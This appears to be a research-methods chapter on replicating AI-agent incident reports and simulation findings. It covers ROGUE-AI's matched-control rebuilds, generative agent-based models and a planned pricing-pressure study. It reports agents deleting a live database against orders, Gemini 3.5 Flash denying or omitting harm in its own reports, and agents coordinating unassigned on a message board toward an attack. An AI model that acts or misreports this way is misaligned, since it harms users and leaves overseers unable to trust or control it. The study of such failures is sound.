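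In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had forbidden changes. One report attributes the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site. In a rebuilt version of the incident, an agent has to repair a search function, and running the software's tests wipes 1,206 live records. The matched control has the same task and tests, but the tests use a temporary database.

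For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard *H* on the harm *h* is

τ_M = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)],

where "do" means that the researchers add or remove the hazard themselves. The difference between the two harm rates estimates this effect if harm is possible with the hazard, impossible without it, and nothing else differs between the versions. Two more conditions determine whether the result bears on the original report. An ordinary attempt at the task must lead to the hazard, and the rebuild must not add any rule, hint or pressure that the report lacks.

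ROGUE-AI checks the first conditions with a scripted, reckless agent. This agent must cause harm in the incident version and none in the control. A program then evaluates each real session from the final state of the files, accounts and messages. It does not use the agent's own report, because Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

The researchers rebuilt 96 incidents in 108 versions and generally ran five current models three times in each version. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. A rebuild counted as "supported" if the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and as "suggestive" if some harm occurred but the difference was not significant.

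| Outcome | Rebuilds |
|---|---|
| Supported in the main runs | 32 |
| Suggestive in the main runs | 23 |
| Harm in the main runs, but no control | 2 |
| No harm in the main runs, harm later with older or weaker models | 23 |
| No harm in the main runs, harm in later rounds of revision | 16 |
| No harm at any stage | 12 |

The paper's headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of rebuilds (96 of 108), which counts every row except the last. In the main runs, 53% of rebuilds produced any harm (51 produced none), and only 30% were supported. The 89% figure is a fair measure of whether some agent can make the reported mistake. The 30% figure is better for judging whether current models make it because of the reported cause, although a larger sample might move some suggestive rebuilds into the supported group.

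The 89% is also higher because the team kept trying other models and revising the rebuilds until harm occurred or no permitted change was left. Wang and colleagues limited this effect by allowing only certain changes, such as extra turns or missing product details, and by making the same changes to the controls.

Results were stable when the same rebuild ran again. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 15 of the rebuilds 30 times, and it caused harm again in every rebuild where it had done so before and in none of the others. Results were less stable when the incidents were rebuilt independently. GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing versions, and the team tested both sets with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Overall harm was almost the same, occurring in 11 of 30 sessions in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old. But the two versions agreed on whether an incident recurred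 in only six of the 11 cases, about as often as expected by chance. Small samples probably explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the average across many rebuilds deserves more trust than the result for any single incident.

Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. A finding may therefore change more in a new setting than with a new model. Single cases can still depend heavily on the model. In the Replit rebuild, the five models together destroyed the records in about half of the sessions, but GPT-5.6 Luna never did, even in 60 additional sessions.

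Researchers can test part of an incident that is too large to rebuild in full. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents in a security evaluation started coordinating on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues tested only the first step, the start of coordination, with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without the key posted requests for it. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted. The reported p-value of 0.0003 treats the agents as independent, but all 35 read each other's posts. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agents can start to coordinate in this way, but poor evidence of how often they do.

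### Testing causes in simulated societies

Matched controls can also test explanations of how groups of agents behave. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built four simulations, based on well-known social science, in which language models play the members of a society. The simulations are a residential block that may segregate, a game about paying into a shared fund, a group discussion that may push opinions to an extreme, and a game in which cooperation may spread as players change groups.

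The researchers tested each proposed cause by adding one sentence to every agent's profile, such as a family's wish not to live mostly among people unlike themselves. They compared the result with the same world without the sentence. They had recorded beforehand which way they expected each sentence to move the outcome. For 12 of the 23 sentences, the 90% interval for the effect lay entirely on the predicted side. If no sentence had any effect, this would have happened for about one of them by chance.

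Liu and colleagues used the shared-fund game to test which of these effects persist when the implementation changes. Four players each decide how much of their 20 credits to contribute, and can then pay to punish one another. The 268 configurations combined four models with different wordings of the added sentence, the profiles and the game description. Without the added sentence, players contributed something in 84.8% of their decisions.

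| Added sentence, in substance | Prediction | Change in how often players contribute (points) | Change if the sentence comes near the start of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take whatever leaves you the most credits | Less often | −78.6 | Almost the same |
| You will not meet these people again | Less often | −11.5 | Similar |
| Put in what you expect others to put in | More often | +12.0 | About +4 |
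| You dislike ending with less than others | More often | +0.4 | About −10.5 |
| You will pay to make a point | More often | −2.7 | Similar |

Only the instruction to take the most credits held up in every respect. It had the strongest effect in all four models, and all 26 wordings lowered contributions. This is also the least surprising result, because the instruction practically tells players not to contribute. The conclusions for the other four sentences varied by model. Half the wordings about disliking inequality moved contributions in the wrong direction, so two teams that each tested one paraphrase could have reported opposite findings.

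An effect can also recur without supporting the explanation offered for it. In the game with changing groups, a sentence telling players that they tend to copy the people around them raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits. Contributions were already higher in the first period (7.3 credits, compared with 5.7), before anyone had seen what others gave. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sentence changed behaviour, but that this result alone does not show contagion, in which cooperation spreads from player to player. To test for contagion, they would have to hide other players' contributions in some runs.

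Their conclusions apply to a selected group of models. The researchers included only models whose behaviour without the added sentence left room for the outcome to change, and four of 12 candidates qualified for the residential block.

### Reading a failed replication

In *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, Earp and Trafimow (2015) ask whether a failed replication falsifies the original results or the theory that predicted them. It may do neither, because every test also relies on auxiliary assumptions, for example that the agent could see the customer's messages. In agent experiments, a failed replication has four main explanations.

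| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The test was too weak | Calculate the largest effect that the data still allow |
| The new setting lacks a needed condition | Restore the condition and run the test again |
| The model has changed | Run an older model in the new setting, or the new model in the old setting |
| The claim is false or too broad | Rule out the other three as far as possible |

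The strength of the test is the easiest thing to check because it takes only a calculation. According to the intervals Wang and colleagues used, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20% after 15 sessions without harm, and 11% after 30.

A missing condition is harder to spot, but a team can look for one by running an agent that should show the effect. Wang and colleagues told an inexpensive model to follow every instruction it met, and treated a rebuild as suspect if even this agent did no harm. The check flagged 44 of the 51 rebuilds that had failed in the main runs, but only six of the 55 that were supported or suggestive. In the shared-fund game, Liu and colleagues found that an instruction to maximise earnings kept contributions near zero, so any test of what lowers contributions would have failed there even if the proposed cause was real.

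The 51 failures in ROGUE-AI give a rare breakdown of these explanations. In 23 of the rebuilds, older or weaker models caused the harm without any change to the setting. This suggests that current models have stopped making those mistakes, but it is an inference, because few of the original reports name the model involved. Another 16 rebuilds showed harm in later rounds, including three where the agent needed more turns and eight where the rebuild had been missing a detail of the product.

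The remaining 12 are unresolved. Seven concern deleted files or cloud systems, and their reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it. The rebuilds can't show whether those reports gave the wrong cause or left out a necessary detail.

### Can a failure always be excused?

Critics of conceptual replication argue that it cannot refute a claim, because researchers can always blame a failure on the new setting. *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?* examines the opposing view, that conceptual replications are common and test a claim better than direct ones. That view is hard to defend if failures go unpublished. Suppose ten teams test a false claim in ten settings, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and readers who see only that success will think the claim has passed a demanding test.

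Under Nosek and Errington's definition of replication, a failure has to count against the claim. They take it as a sign that the finding may be more limited than people had recognised. If the original claim was stated without limits, it covers the new setting too, so its defenders can't call the test unfair. They can narrow the claim, but that means giving up part of it.

An excuse for a failed replication is legitimate if it leads to a new test. Of the 51 failed rebuilds, 11 lacked a product detail that the report had omitted. When the team supplied it, eight of the 11 showed the harm, so the excuse was right in those cases. The missing detail was not enough to explain the other three failures, and another excuse of the same kind for them should be less convincing.

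Even an imperfect test can change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true. If it is true, there is a 75% chance that the new setting has the conditions the effect needs, and the study detects the effect in such a setting 80% of the time. The false-positive rate is 5%. A success then raises the reader's confidence to about 97%, and a failure lowers it to about 49%. If a separate check confirms that the setting has the needed conditions, a failure lowers it to about 33%, because missing conditions can no longer explain the failure.

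### A full design: pressure on price

Project Vend led to the claim that agents yield to social pressure on price. Stated as cause and effect, the claim is that an agent that controls prices will charge customers who insist on a discount, without offering any new reason, less than customers who ask once. A test requires an agent that can lower prices, knows that discounts reduce profit, and receives the customers' replies. The claim does not depend on snacks, an office messaging service or customers who work for an AI company.

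The new setting is a simulated bicycle repair workshop that quotes prices by email. The agent receives a price list, the cost of each repair and an instruction to make a profit. The team writes its own scaffold, so a quirk of Andon Labs' software can't produce the result.

The workshops are paired, and both workshops in a pair receive the same 20 customers in the same order, with the same bicycles and faults. Every customer asks for a discount once in the opening message and sends two more messages after the quote. In one workshop, customers use the two later messages to repeat the request and call the price unfair. In the other, they use messages of the same length to ask about collection times. No customer mentions a competitor's price, since an agent that matches it would be responding to information rather than pressure. The team writes at least five versions of the insistent messages,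 because Liu and colleagues' results show how much can depend on one wording.

A program calculates the average reduction from the list price in each workshop. It counts refunds, credits and free parts as reductions, so that an agent can't appear firm by holding its price and giving money back later. The program also records when each reduction happens. If the first customer in the pressured workshops gets a lower opening quote before anyone has insisted, something other than pressure must explain it.

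Before any pressured runs, the team tests the workshop with ordinary customers. If the agent never gives a discount or always gives the largest it can, the team adjusts the prompt until discounts can rise or fall, then keeps the prompt fixed. The team also runs an agent told to grant every request. If the measure works, it should show this agent giving larger discounts to insistent customers.

The team uses two models, a Claude model like the original shopkeeper and one from a different developer. It uses dated snapshots of both and analyses each model separately.

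The team treats five percentage points as the smallest extra discount that matters, because a discount that size would halve the profit of a workshop with a 10% margin. Suppose pilot runs show that the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of eight points. With 24 pairs per model, the 95% interval extends about 3.4 points either side of the average difference. If the true effect is five points, the study has a slightly better than 80% chance of detecting it. If there is no effect, the study has about the same chance of ruling out an effect that large.

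| 95% interval for the extra discount under pressure | Verdict for that model |
|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Supported, though the effect is small if the interval also lies below 5 points |
| Includes zero and lies below 5 points | Contradicted for any effect large enough to matter |
| Includes zero and 5 points | Inconclusive |
| Entirely below zero | Contradicted, because pressure raises prices |

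The study needs 96 simulated workshops, plus the runs for the checks. A negative result is a real possibility. ROGUE-AI recreated two incidents in which someone talked an agent into a harmful act, and none of the five models caused harm under that persuasion in the main runs. But agents may refuse a harmful act more readily than a customer's request for a 10% discount.

In case the result is negative, the team should also run a simulated snack shop with the same models and the same kinds of messages. If the models give in at the snack shop but not at the workshop, the effect depends on the setting. If they give in at neither, newer models may have stopped giving in, or the original discounts may have had another cause. Testing the oldest available Claude model in both businesses would help distinguish these two explanations.

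Suppose the Claude model gives insistent customers an extra seven points, with an interval from 3.6 to 10.4, and the other model gives them one extra point, with an interval from −2.4 to 4.4. The rule supports the claim for Claude and contradicts it for the other model. The team still has to compare the models directly before concluding that they differ, because the rule can give different verdicts for nearly equal effects. Here the gap is six points, with an interval from about 1 to 11, so the models probably differ, and the claim that "agents yield to social pressure on price" is too broad.
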